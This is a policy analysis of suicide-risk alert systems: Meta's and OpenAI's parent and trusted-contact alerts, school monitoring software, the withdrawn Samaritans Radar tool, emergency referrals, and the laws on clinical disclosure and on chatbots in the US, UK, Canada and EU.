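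Meta can reasonably defend being stricter about searches than about chats, because a teenager might search for "suicide" for a school essay, while a conversation usually gives reviewers more to go on. Still, telling reviewers to pass unclear cases limits what human review can achieve, because it tends to make them pass more false flags. In the invented example for Trusted Contact, precision fell sharply when reviewers passed more of those flags.

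The rule also means that parents have to interpret ambiguous words without seeing them. They know their child far better than a reviewer does and might immediately recognize a song lyric or a running joke if they could read it. Showing them the words would make false alarms easier to dismiss, but it would greatly reduce the teenager's privacy. I think Meta is right to withhold the words, but it should therefore require stronger evidence of risk before sending an alert.

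### What parents do after an alert

The Molly Rose Foundation is a British charity set up by the family of a 14-year-old who died after viewing suicide and self-harm material online. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, said Instagram's alerts would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversations that follow, according to Hello Rayo's *London charity criticises Instagram's new parent alerts*.

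MMGuardian is a paid app that scans a child's texts, social media and web browsing and alerts the parent to possible suicide risk. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues) surveyed 217 American parents within two weeks of an alert. Of these, 69 (32%) had not known of any risk before the alert. About three-quarters asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third restricted access to lethal means, for instance by locking up dangerous items. Most told their child they loved them. Very few punished the child or ignored the alert.

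Burrows seems right that parents are frightened, since nervousness was the strongest emotion they reported. Many also blamed themselves, but most coped better than "ill-prepared" suggests. The main exceptions were the quarter who never asked about suicide and the nearly one-third who limited their child's phone use, which a teenager could easily take as a punishment.

Of the 217 parents, 156 (72%) said the alert had brought them closer to their child, while about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. The researchers didn't ask the children, who might have given different answers. The families were also unusual, because more than half of the parents had had suicidal thoughts at some point and nearly two-thirds of the children were already in treatment.

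The study can't show how often the alerts were right, because Burke and colleagues left out parents who weren't at all concerned after reading their alert. It also can't settle whether parents develop alert fatigue, because anyone who had stopped reading the alerts was unlikely to answer a survey about them. The parents who did answer had received about 15 alerts each on average, and 151 (70%) still opened the latest one within five minutes.

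The same researchers are now developing guidance for parents who receive alerts. According to *Helping Parents Navigate Child Suicide Risk*, a page by MRI, the institute that funded the survey, the next study will test whether this guidance reduces the suicidal thoughts young people report.

### Evidence from school monitoring

American schools have sent similar alerts for years, on a much larger scale. Almost half of the country's schoolchildren use school devices that software monitors for signs of self-harm or suicide, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). One of the main products, Gaggle, covers about six million students. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that an algorithm scans what students write on school accounts around the clock and sends screenshots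 to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if the problem might be serious. School staff then decide whether to call the parents. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, estimated that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to public records cited in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The alerts also covered nudity, violence and other matters, so two-thirds isn't the error rate for suicide alerts alone. That is still a high share for a system with human reviewers, and Meta's reviewers may face a similar problem.

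Alerts have piled up quickly in other districts. In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrollment, within a year. The school district of New Franklin, Missouri, uses a different program, Bark, which has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts for about 400 students since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is at least 500 alerts per student, so it seems unlikely that anyone reads them all carefully.

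Some alerts do bring help. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know about a problem until the school calls. In Neosho, Missouri, a police officer woke a mother before dawn to check on her 16-year-old daughter, The New York Times reported in *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens*. The mother hadn't known that the school's software was tracking what her daughter typed. Near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking asked for help by deliberately writing messages that Gaggle would pass on to staff.

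It is harder to say how often help arrives, or whether that help does any good. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic, so we can't assume that all 72 hospitalizations helped.

GoGuardian (2025), which sells a rival product called Beacon, cites a study that found youth suicide rates 26% lower in counties using it, after adjusting for demographic and regional differences. This is weak evidence because counties that buy such software may also have more counselors or take suicide prevention more seriously. An effect that large across a whole county would also be surprising from a program that monitors school accounts. WHYY, the Philadelphia public broadcaster, reports that no outside research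 shows that these tools accurately identify students at risk. RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counselors to respond.

School monitoring has also revealed students' sexuality or gender identity to adults. Bryan and Lurye found that the screenshots had potentially outed at least six students in Vancouver to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to drop Gaggle, partly because of the risk of outing students.

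A survey in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) suggests that it isn't rare for monitoring to out students. In it, 13% of students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The Center put the figure at 29% among LGBTQ+ students. The survey polled 860 high schoolers, according to Government Technology, so the LGBTQ+ group must have been considerably smaller. These percentages don't measure how many students were outed, because one incident could lead a whole class to answer yes.

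ChatGPT's and Meta's alerts probably reveal less than a Gaggle screenshot, since they leave out the conversation. But a parent who gets one will ask what is wrong. A teenager whose distress is about being gay then has to lie or come out, possibly that evening.

### What child safety experts recommend

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American practitioners, many of them social workers, therapists, counselors or psychologists, who work with vulnerable young people. They had an AI agent draft 100 scenarios in which imaginary young people face problems such as abuse, bullying or an eating disorder. They chose 12 of the resulting messages and collected two real chatbot replies to each. Each practitioner saw two or three cases and explained what was good or bad about the replies.

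Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to act as a bridge to human support, without refusing to talk or trying to be a therapist. In principle, an alert does this. But the practitioners were wary of assuming that a parent is the right person. One criticized a chatbot for telling a hungry child to talk to a parent, since the family might lack food because of that parent's addiction. Another warned that telling a pregnant teenager to talk to her parents could be life-threatening in some communities. In one case the practitioners disagreed, with one saying that sending the child to their mother could be very dangerous and another endorsing it.

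Many of them would have the chatbot ask about the young person's situation before giving advice. One would list a trusted adult or school counselor first among the people to turn to. An automatic alert goes to whichever parent linked the account, without any question about the young person's situation. Someone, perhaps the parent, decided months earlier whom to trust.

The practitioners gave their views on chatbot replies in July and August 2025, before OpenAI launched its parental alerts, so they weren't judging the alerts. Cha and colleagues connect those views to the alerts in their discussion, where they point out that a guardian who monitors a user could be the person harming them. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they do suggest that teenagers should be able to name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to receive the alert when a parent is not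 safe to tell.

### The parent's right to know and the teenager's privacy

Parents have a strong claim to be told when their teenager is at risk. They are legally responsible for the child's safety, and a teenager usually depends on them to find treatment, pay for it and get there. Parents can also lock up medicines at home immediately, which a helpline cannot do. Many will not find out without an alert. Burke and colleagues review studies in which about 35 to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely and urged Meta to adopt the alerts, accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but thinks parents need to know when a child may be at risk of self-harm.

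Safety is also an argument for confidentiality. Cha and colleagues cite research showing that children may withhold sensitive information if they aren't assured that it will stay private. If teenagers expect an alert, some will stop confiding in the chatbot and won't turn to anyone else. School monitoring has already had this effect. The Vancouver counselor said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them, and an Oklahoma student, Zoe Reiland, told reporters that she had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. DESIblitz reported Burrows's warning that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good".

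Teenagers also need some privacy for its own sake. Boudreaux argues that constant surveillance by adults would make it hard for teenagers to develop a private life, make mistakes and work through difficult feelings.

Therapists who treat teenagers usually deal with this conflict by explaining at the start what they will keep private and what they would have to tell a parent. This seems like the right model. When a teenager is in acute danger, a parent should nearly always be told, unless the parent is the danger. The case for telling a parent is much weaker when a teenager has made one dark remark that a trained reviewer can't interpret, and the chatbot could first ask what they meant. Either way, the teenager should know the rule in advance. In Durham, according to a former student, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was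 testing Gaggle, and the software then reported what a classmate had disclosed.

### How far this evidence applies to adults

A teenager has to accept the link to a parent's account, but that isn't consent in the same sense as an adult's choice of a trusted contact. An adult can pick a friend instead of a parent, or pick nobody. Parents can make the link a condition of having a phone, and they find out if the teenager removes it.

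The evidence on detection should apply fairly well to adults, since their jokes and fiction are just as easy to misread. The MMGuardian survey is also a useful guide to how untrained people feel when they receive an alert.

A parent usually lives with the child, can search the house and can insist on a doctor's appointment. An adult's trusted contact may live in another city and has no authority to do these things, so a friend could probably take fewer practical steps after an alert than parents did. But alerts may damage trust less among adults, because they chose the contact and agreed to the alerts. Trials in which suicidal adolescents named their own supporters are closer to the adult feature in this respect.

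## Samaritans Radar and its withdrawal in 2014

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free tool that scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and emailed the subscriber when the wording suggested distress. It did this without the agreement of the people whose tweets it scanned. In ChatGPT, by contrast, adults choose their own trusted contact, and teenagers at least have to accept the link to a parent. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and never brought it back.

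Samaritans, which started Britain's first 24-hour telephone helpline, mostly waits for people to contact it. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016), the charity had identified cases in which people tweeted about suicide, got no reply and then took their own lives. It hoped to give friends a second chance to see such tweets.

### How Radar worked

Subscribers signed up on a website in two steps. The Guardian's *Samaritans Radar analyses Twitter to identify users at risk for suicide* (2014) reported on launch day that software compared the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed with a list of phrases, such as "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to". If a tweet matched, the subscriber got an email without anyone at Samaritans checking the match first. To reassure people about privacy, the charity said in an email quoted in The Register's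 *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) that it did not monitor the tweets "or even view them".

celesteh (2014), a blogger who signed up to try Radar, described what subscribers saw. The email told them that someone they followed might be going through a tough time and linked to a page showing the tweet. The page asked whether the tweet worried them. Those who clicked "yes" got advice, such as checking whether the tweet was out of character, sending a gentle message or approaching the person together with a mutual friend. Nothing on the page dealt with how the subscriber knew the person, who might be an employee they managed.

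One alert reached celesteh about 20 minutes after someone tweeted that they were going to kill themselves "right now", and another took seven minutes. Gmail filed the alert emails under a tab that didn't trigger notifications on celesteh's phone. Even so, Radar could be faster than ChatGPT's alerts, because OpenAI allows its reviewers up to an hour.

In its launch press release, Samaritans (2014) cited a study that found an association between the rate of tweets from users judged to be at risk and suicide rates. This was thin support for Radar, because a list of phrases could track suicide rates across populations well and still be wrong about most of the individuals who use them.

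### The numbers published at the time

In the days before the suspension, Digiday (2014) reported that about 3,000 people had subscribed and that Radar was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts. ITV News' *Samaritans twitter monitoring app accused of invading privacy* (2014) put the number of subscribers at 4,000. By Digiday's figures, Radar was monitoring an average of more than 500 accounts per subscriber. Some of these accounts belonged to organisations, but most of the people who owned the rest probably didn't know they were being monitored.

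Digiday, citing The Register, also reported that only 4% of flagged tweets had been "validated as genuine". That would mean 24 false alarms for every correct alert. But Digiday doesn't explain who validated the tweets or how many there were. The figure may come from subscribers' feedback, in which case it measures how often a flagged tweet worried them, not how often its writer was in danger.

The publicity probably made Radar look worse than it would have been in ordinary use, because people were setting it off on purpose. The Register's reporter triggered an alert with a joke, and Digiday reproduced a tweet about ending a mixtape with some smooth jazz. Samaritans admitted on its website that Radar was "not good at sarcasm or jokes yet". Other false alarms would have continued after the publicity faded, because people who campaign about suicide or support others online often use the same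 words as people in a crisis. One of celesteh's alerts, for example, concerned a tweet that criticised Samaritans' own billboards as a response to suicides on the railway.

### The objections from people Radar was meant to help

Much of the anger came from Twitter users with mental health problems. Baines (2014), in *Samaritans Radar*, quoted a former Samaritans volunteer who asked readers to imagine tweeting in a crisis at 3am while a stalker among their followers got an alert about every tweet. Anyone can follow a public Twitter account without permission, so a stalker could have used Radar to monitor a victim by following them and subscribing.

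Someone had used bearfacedlady's tweets to stalk her in 2011, and the police had advised her to make her account private (bearfacedlady, 2014). Joe Ferns, Samaritans' policy director, later gave the same advice to anyone who didn't want Radar to scan their tweets. She objected that she would have to withdraw from most of Twitter to escape an app she had never signed up to.

The activist Adrian Short started a petition to close Radar. The petition warned that stalkers and bullies could step up their abuse when their targets were especially low, and that even people who wanted to help might not do it well, according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. More than 1,000 people signed within days. TheJournal.ie's *Samaritans seeks legal advice over controversial new 'suicide prevention app'* reported that Samaritans condemned bullying and told victims to report it to Twitter.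 But victims had no way of knowing whether an alert had prompted the abuse.

The charity's main defence was that subscribers saw only tweets they could have read anyway. celesteh agreed, and thought Radar much less invasive than Facebook. A commenter on Baines's post doubted that stalkers needed an app, because in the commenter's experience they follow every tweet. That may be true of the most obsessive, but Radar would have made it easier for less dedicated bullies to find vulnerable moments. Responsible Data argues more generally that a public tweet isn't equally visible to everyone. Someone with few followers who tweets in the middle of the night can reasonably expect almost nobody to notice, and Radar made it more likely that someone would.

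Critics also feared that people would censor themselves. At the launch, Ferns had argued that failing to address online distress risked driving conversations about it "underground". Many of the people having those conversations thought Radar would have that effect. Nobody could find out whether a follower had subscribed, so even people whom Radar wasn't monitoring had a reason to be careful.

### The dispute over data protection

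In its prepared answers to press questions, Samaritans argued that "user privacy is not an issue" because Radar used only public data. Baines, who chaired a national association of data protection officers, replied that an alert combined a public tweet with a judgment, made by software and sent in the charity's name, that the writer might need help.

Samaritans also planned to keep flagged tweets for 30 days and to count how often Radar flagged each person. Within two days of the launch, the charity had cut the period to seven days and removed the count from its description of Radar, which Ferns called a leftover from an earlier stage of development. At first only organisations could ask to be left out. Samaritans soon let individuals do the same, but they had to know about Radar and contact the charity.

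On November 4, Samaritans argued that it was not the "data controller", the party that decides why and how personal data are used and so carries most of the legal duties. It added that if it was, exemptions would probably apply because "vital interests" were at stake. *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), another post by Baines on Information Rights and Wrongs, rejected both claims. Samaritans had launched the tool under its own name and was keeping a list of people to exclude, which would make no sense if it had no control over the data. The exemption covered only processing necessary to protect someone, where consent was impossible or unreasonable to expect. Samaritans could have built a version for people who agreed to have their own tweets scanned.

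Later that month, Samaritans still denied being a data controller but volunteered to take on a controller's obligations, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *The voluntary data controller* (2014).

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, sided with the critics in a letter of December 19, 2014, which Baines obtained and published in *ICO* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2015). The regulator concluded that Samaritans was a data controller and that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. It reasoned that people who tweet in public don't expect their words to trigger an email from Samaritans suggesting that they are struggling. Such an email carries weight because people respect the charity, and it might be about someone who was not in distress. The regulator cited the 4% figure from the press without checking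 it, and questioned whether a system that was wrong so often could be fair.

The letter also helps explain why the reaction took Samaritans by surprise. The charity had spent a year on Radar without completing a full privacy assessment. It told ITV News that young people with mental health problems had helped test the tool, but the regulator noted that most testers had some connection to the project and many were keen for it to succeed.

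The regulator knew of no complaints indicating that anyone had suffered damage. This is weak evidence that Radar was harmless, because Samaritans never told people when it sent an alert about them.

### From suspension to closure

Ferns announced the suspension on November 7, apologised to anyone Radar had distressed and said that Samaritans would test changes to make it safer. A week later the charity apologised again and told subscribers that it had deactivated their accounts and was deleting the data, as Business Insider's *Samaritans Has Pulled Its Suicide Prevention Radar App* (2014) reported. Samaritans closed Radar permanently on March 10, 2015. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, said Radar was "not the right online tool", according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015).

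Samaritans then spent six months consulting professionals, its own volunteers and people who had sought help online. It now acknowledges on its website that it never notified the people Radar monitored or asked for their consent. In a later summary of research by Julie Brownlie and Frances Shaw at Edinburgh University, Samaritans warns that using algorithms to find distress on social media can amount to "emotional surveillance". It also describes a conflict that better software wouldn't resolve. Some people need to feel safe to express suicidal thoughts without anyone intervening, while those who read them may feel a responsibility to respond.

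### Who enrols whom

Many of Radar's faults stem from who signed up for it. The person who wanted to receive alerts enrolled and decided whose words the software would scan. With ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, users agree to have their own words scanned and choose who will be alerted, and the contact must also agree.

If Samaritans Radar had required the people it monitored to enrol themselves, they would have known about the monitoring and had a way to leave. This would also have met the central legal objection. A stalker could not have started monitoring someone just by following them, although a controlling partner might still have insisted on being the contact. Self-censorship would mostly have been limited to people who had enrolled, instead of affecting anyone who tweeted in public.

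An alert system is likely to reach fewer people if users have to enrol themselves. With a few thousand sign-ups, Radar covered 1.6 million accounts, including people who would never have asked a friend to look out for them because they felt like a burden or didn't realise they were ill. A company disappointed by low uptake might therefore be tempted to let the watcher enrol the user instead. A better compromise would be to let a worried relative ask the service to send the user an invitation, provided that nothing is scanned for alerts until the user accepts.

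### What consent would not have fixed

Radar would have flagged jokes as distress even if everyone it monitored had enrolled. Human reviewers could have caught many of these errors, but perhaps not enough. If 4 of every 100 flagged tweets were genuine, and reviewers passed 95% of those and 10% of the rest (the same invented rates as in the earlier ChatGPT example), about 13 alerts would go out and fewer than 4 would be correct. Precision would rise from 4% to only 28%. For half the alerts to be correct, reviewers would have to reject about 96% of the false flags, and a single tweet gives them much less information than a long conversation with a chatbot.

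Reviewers also can't make an unsafe recipient safe. An accurate version of Radar would have been more useful to a stalker than one that mostly flagged jokes.

Short alerts that leave out the user's words would protect users less here than in private chatbot conversations, because Radar's alerts linked to tweets that were already public. The harmful part was the hint that someone was vulnerable at that moment, which even the shortest alert has to include. Leaving out the tweet would also have made false alarms harder to dismiss, since subscribers who read it could often recognise a joke within seconds.

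The Register warned that people would start ignoring Radar if it raised too many false alarms. Having the watched person enrol might reduce this problem, since a contact who had agreed to look out for one friend would get far fewer alerts than a subscriber who followed hundreds of accounts. But the contact could still miss the email or not know what to say, and nobody would get an alert about a person who kept quiet.

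Samaritans told Digiday that it strongly believed Radar would "ultimately save lives". Radar ran for only nine days, too short a time to find out, and the charity published no figures on how many subscribers contacted the person they had been alerted to, or how those conversations went. The episode is good evidence that many people at risk will reject alerts they haven't agreed to, but it doesn't show whether alerts they had agreed to would have helped them.

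## Emergency services and the law on telling others without consent

A company that thinks a user is about to attempt suicide can call the emergency services instead of alerting a friend. Nobody has to set this up in advance, so it could reach the many users who never name a trusted contact. But police or an ambulance crew may arrive at the home of someone who didn't agree to the call and may be in no danger.

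### What Meta and OpenAI do

Meta already calls the emergency services about Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide. Responders may then carry out a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is safe. Meta made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. In July 2026, it announced that it was building a way to do the same when an adult or teenager talking to Meta AI seems to be at imminent risk of suicide.

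A friend who sees a post can respond to it. Nobody else sees a private chat, so if the company does nothing, perhaps nobody will. But users also have more reason to expect privacy in a chat. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement whether Meta AI users will be able to opt out.

The number of referrals could become very large. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If it referred 1% of them, it would pass Meta's yearly total in less than two weeks.

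In September 2025, OpenAI was still not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Sam Altman then raised the possibility of contacting the authorities when young people discuss suicide, ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported. He feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT before taking their own lives. This figure is a guess based on ChatGPT's popularity, not a count of conversations. He assumed that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT.

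OpenAI's current policy treats suicide and violence differently. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published nine days before Trusted Contact, says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. If users are at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT gives them crisis resources, encourages them to turn to professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI doesn't repeat its 2025 statement that it makes no referrals for self-harm, so it may have left room for exceptions.

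An ambulance crew needs an address, but a chatbot company may have only the user's email address and a rough location. A trusted contact usually knows where the user lives and can call the emergency services and tell them.

### What happens after someone calls the emergency services

Emergency crews can do things that most friends can't, such as force a door open or give medical treatment on the spot. For someone who has already attempted suicide, sending a crew may be the only response that works. The benefit of a visit is much less clear for someone who is thinking about suicide but has not acted.

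Helpline counselors can often avoid sending emergency services. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the American national helpline from people counselors judged to be at imminent risk. Counselors persuaded the caller to work with them on staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. A reviewer who can only read a transcript can't try persuasion first, and would presumably make more unnecessary referrals.

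A welfare check can end in involuntary hospitalization, which may be harmful in borderline cases. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary admission. Some doctors there admit patients much more readily than others, and which doctor a person sees is largely a matter of chance, so the researchers could compare similar people who were and weren't hospitalized. Among people whom some doctors might admit and others might not, hospitalization nearly doubled both the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months and the risk of being charged with a violent crime.

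This finding doesn't apply to people in such obvious danger that any doctor would admit them. But the evidence is worrying for borderline cases, and a company working from ambiguous messages would probably refer many of them.

The police may also injure or kill the person they came to help. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five people killed had shown signs of mental illness. This figure doesn't measure the risk of a welfare check, because the database includes people who were threatening others and leaves out visits that ended peacefully. The risk on any single visit is presumably small, but the company has little control over it because local practice determines whether armed officers or a mental health team responds.

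People who have been through an involuntary admission may be less willing to seek help later. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people with this experience, and most described some damage to their trust, including reluctance to tell anyone about suicidal feelings again. Forty interviews can't show how common this is. Fear of the police can also put people off seeking help, even without a bad experience of their own, as Alice Carrier's messages to ChatGPT suggest.

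Much of what would matter for Meta's plan hasn't been measured. Meta doesn't report how many of its 19,000 referrals reached someone in danger, how many led to a hospital admission, or whether anyone got hurt. No study appears to follow people after a referral from a technology company, or to compare a welfare check with a call from a friend. Meta could start to collect this evidence by introducing its new referrals country by country and comparing outcomes before and after. It should also check whether users become less willing to mention suicide to Meta AI once they know that it might call the police.

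Until then, companies should require stronger evidence to call the police than to alert a friend. In the earlier example, alerting parents made sense when the chance of danger was above 10%. If an unnecessary police visit does as much harm as a necessary one does good, the same formula gives a threshold of 50%.

### When clinicians may tell others

Doctors and therapists have faced this conflict for decades. The best-known American case began in 1969, when a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her.

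In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone their patient seriously threatens. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the potential victim, calling the police or taking some other step. Many states have since adopted a similar duty, while others allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

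The Tarasoff duty concerns danger to other people. Two years after the Tarasoff ruling, in *Bellah v. Greenspoon*, a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to a psychiatrist whose patient had died by suicide. The patient's parents had complained that the psychiatrist didn't tell them of the risk. A psychiatrist who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a suicide may still be liable for malpractice, but the court did not require the psychiatrist to break confidentiality. OpenAI's policy on calling the police makes much the same distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself.

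Under HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, clinicians may disclose a patient's information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the patient or anyone else. The recipient, who can be a relative, must be reasonably able to help. HIPAA doesn't require clinicians to make these disclosures.

HIPAA lets clinicians share information with relatives, close friends or anyone else the patient identifies, as long as it is directly relevant to that person's involvement in the patient's care. Patients who are present and able to decide must normally have a chance to object. In an emergency, or if the patient is incapacitated, clinicians may share information if they judge that doing so is in the patient's best interests. Clinicians who tell a worried mother that HIPAA prevents them from talking to her are therefore often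 wrong, and the law doesn't stop them from listening to her either.

Families bereaved by suicide had often complained that clinicians told them nothing, so Britain's health department and several professional bodies issued a consensus statement in 2014 and revised it in 2021. The statement encourages clinicians to ask patients routinely whether and how they want family and friends involved, ideally before a crisis. It also notes that someone at imminent risk of suicide may lack the capacity to decide about sharing information, in which case clinicians can disclose what is necessary in the patient's best interests.

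Britain's rules are more restrictive when a patient has capacity. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, says they should usually respect an adult's refusal to let them share information, even if this leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death. The decision to share therefore depends a good deal on a capacity assessment that a trained person makes face to face, and a chatbot company has no comparable way to make one.

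### Why these rules don't automatically apply to chatbots

HIPAA covers health insurers, most health care providers and the contractors that handle medical information for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, even if users tell the chatbot things they would tell a doctor. It might cover a chatbot supplied by a hospital. The General Medical Council's guidance applies to doctors, and the Tarasoff duty rests on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient.

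Companies therefore have neither a therapist's duty to protect others nor a therapist's duty of confidentiality, although general privacy law and their own promises to users still limit what they can reveal. In Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), the psychiatrist Dr Hyler called chatbots "confidants without responsibility", partly because they did not alert parents, therapists or emergency services. OpenAI had launched alerts to parents the month before, but the criticism still applied to adult users.

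Courts could still decide that chatbot companies have a duty to act. Adam Raine's parents are suing for negligence, wrongful death and defective design, alleging that ChatGPT failed to escalate his conversations even though they mentioned suicide more than 200 times. Hyler noted that a central question was whether Section 230, an American law that largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers text an AI system writes.

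Simply extending the Tarasoff duty to chatbot companies would be a mistake. A therapist has a limited number of patients, knows their history and can ask them what they meant, whereas a company would have to judge millions of strangers from text. The company would also have a strong incentive to report too many of them, because a missed suicide could lead to a costly lawsuit, while few people would sue over an unnecessary police visit.

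### What chatbot laws require

Legislators have mostly required companies to direct users to help, not to tell anyone else about them. The California Legislature's first such law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could well cover a general assistant like ChatGPT.

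Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured because an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't require operators to notify a relative, a trusted contact or the police.

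From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. The figures will show how often chatbots display a hotline number, but not whether anyone called it. They will also be easy to misread, because a chatbot that wrongly flags thousands of song lyrics would have more referrals than one that rarely makes a mistake.

Under New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. As in California's first law, the required message goes to the user, and nobody has to notify a contact the user has chosen.

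On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, named after Adam Raine. Chatbot operators must alert a child's parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could face liability if they fail to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill.

An earlier version, from July, would have required operators to notify a parent within 12 hours, but only if the child's account was linked to the parent's, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Twelve hours is a long time in a suicidal crisis. That version would also have required operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent might be notified, which would make the children less likely to feel betrayed by an alert.

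That version had a potentially serious gap. Parents would have received a notification if there was a substantial risk of a "covered harm", which the bill defined as harm proximately caused by using the chatbot. Read literally, this could have left out a teenager who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts caused by bullying at school, even though the parents would need to know almost as urgently.

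### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada is considering a different kind of crisis protocol. The government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on June 10, 2026, and the House of Commons heritage committee held hearings on it in November. The bill was not yet law in early December. The committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026).

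Section 51 of the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone. It would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and offers human contact. This is stricter than California's requirement, under which a chatbot could presumably give a hotline number and continue the conversation.

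The interruption could help someone whose chatbot was making things worse. It would also apply to a person who mentions a passive wish to be dead and mainly wants to talk. The bill makes no exception for users who have already refused help, so operators would apparently have to interrupt each time the user brought up suicide. A user who had rejected crisis lines might move to another chatbot.

The bill doesn't require notice to a trusted contact, but section 52 could allow the government to add further measures for such emergencies by regulation, which might include such notice. The law professor Michael Geist criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), a post on the House debate. Parliament would do better to debate a rule this intrusive openly than to leave it to the cabinet or a regulator.

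C-34 also distinguishes between danger to others and danger to oneself. Operators would have to tell the regulator what criteria, if any, they use to decide whether to notify the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure "another individual". This requirement doesn't cover suicide risk. If Meta extends its emergency referrals to chatbot conversations in Canada, this part of the bill wouldn't require it to disclose how it chooses which users at risk of suicide to refer.

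### Consent under European data protection law

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature uses the personal data of both the user and the contact. The user gives OpenAI the contact's name and email address before the contact has agreed to anything, so OpenAI can't rely on the contact's consent at that point. In countries where it needs a legal ground, it instead cites its "legitimate interests" in providing safety features and protecting people's lives and health. In exceptional cases involving a serious or imminent threat to life or safety, it may also rely on "vital interests". Contacts can object by declining the invitation or removing themselves later.

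Relying on a legitimate interest seems reasonable for an email address. The user's data are far more sensitive, because an alert reveals to someone that the user has talked about suicide. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats mental health information as a special category, which companies may not process unless a specific exception applies, and a legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions.

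The obvious exception is explicit consent. Users would have to agree through a clear statement, knowing what the contact will learn and that software will look for signs of suicide risk and people may read their conversations. They would also need a real choice. OpenAI's setup includes a consent box, which may be enough if its wording covers all of this. The company doesn't state on its help page which legal ground it relies on for users' own health data.

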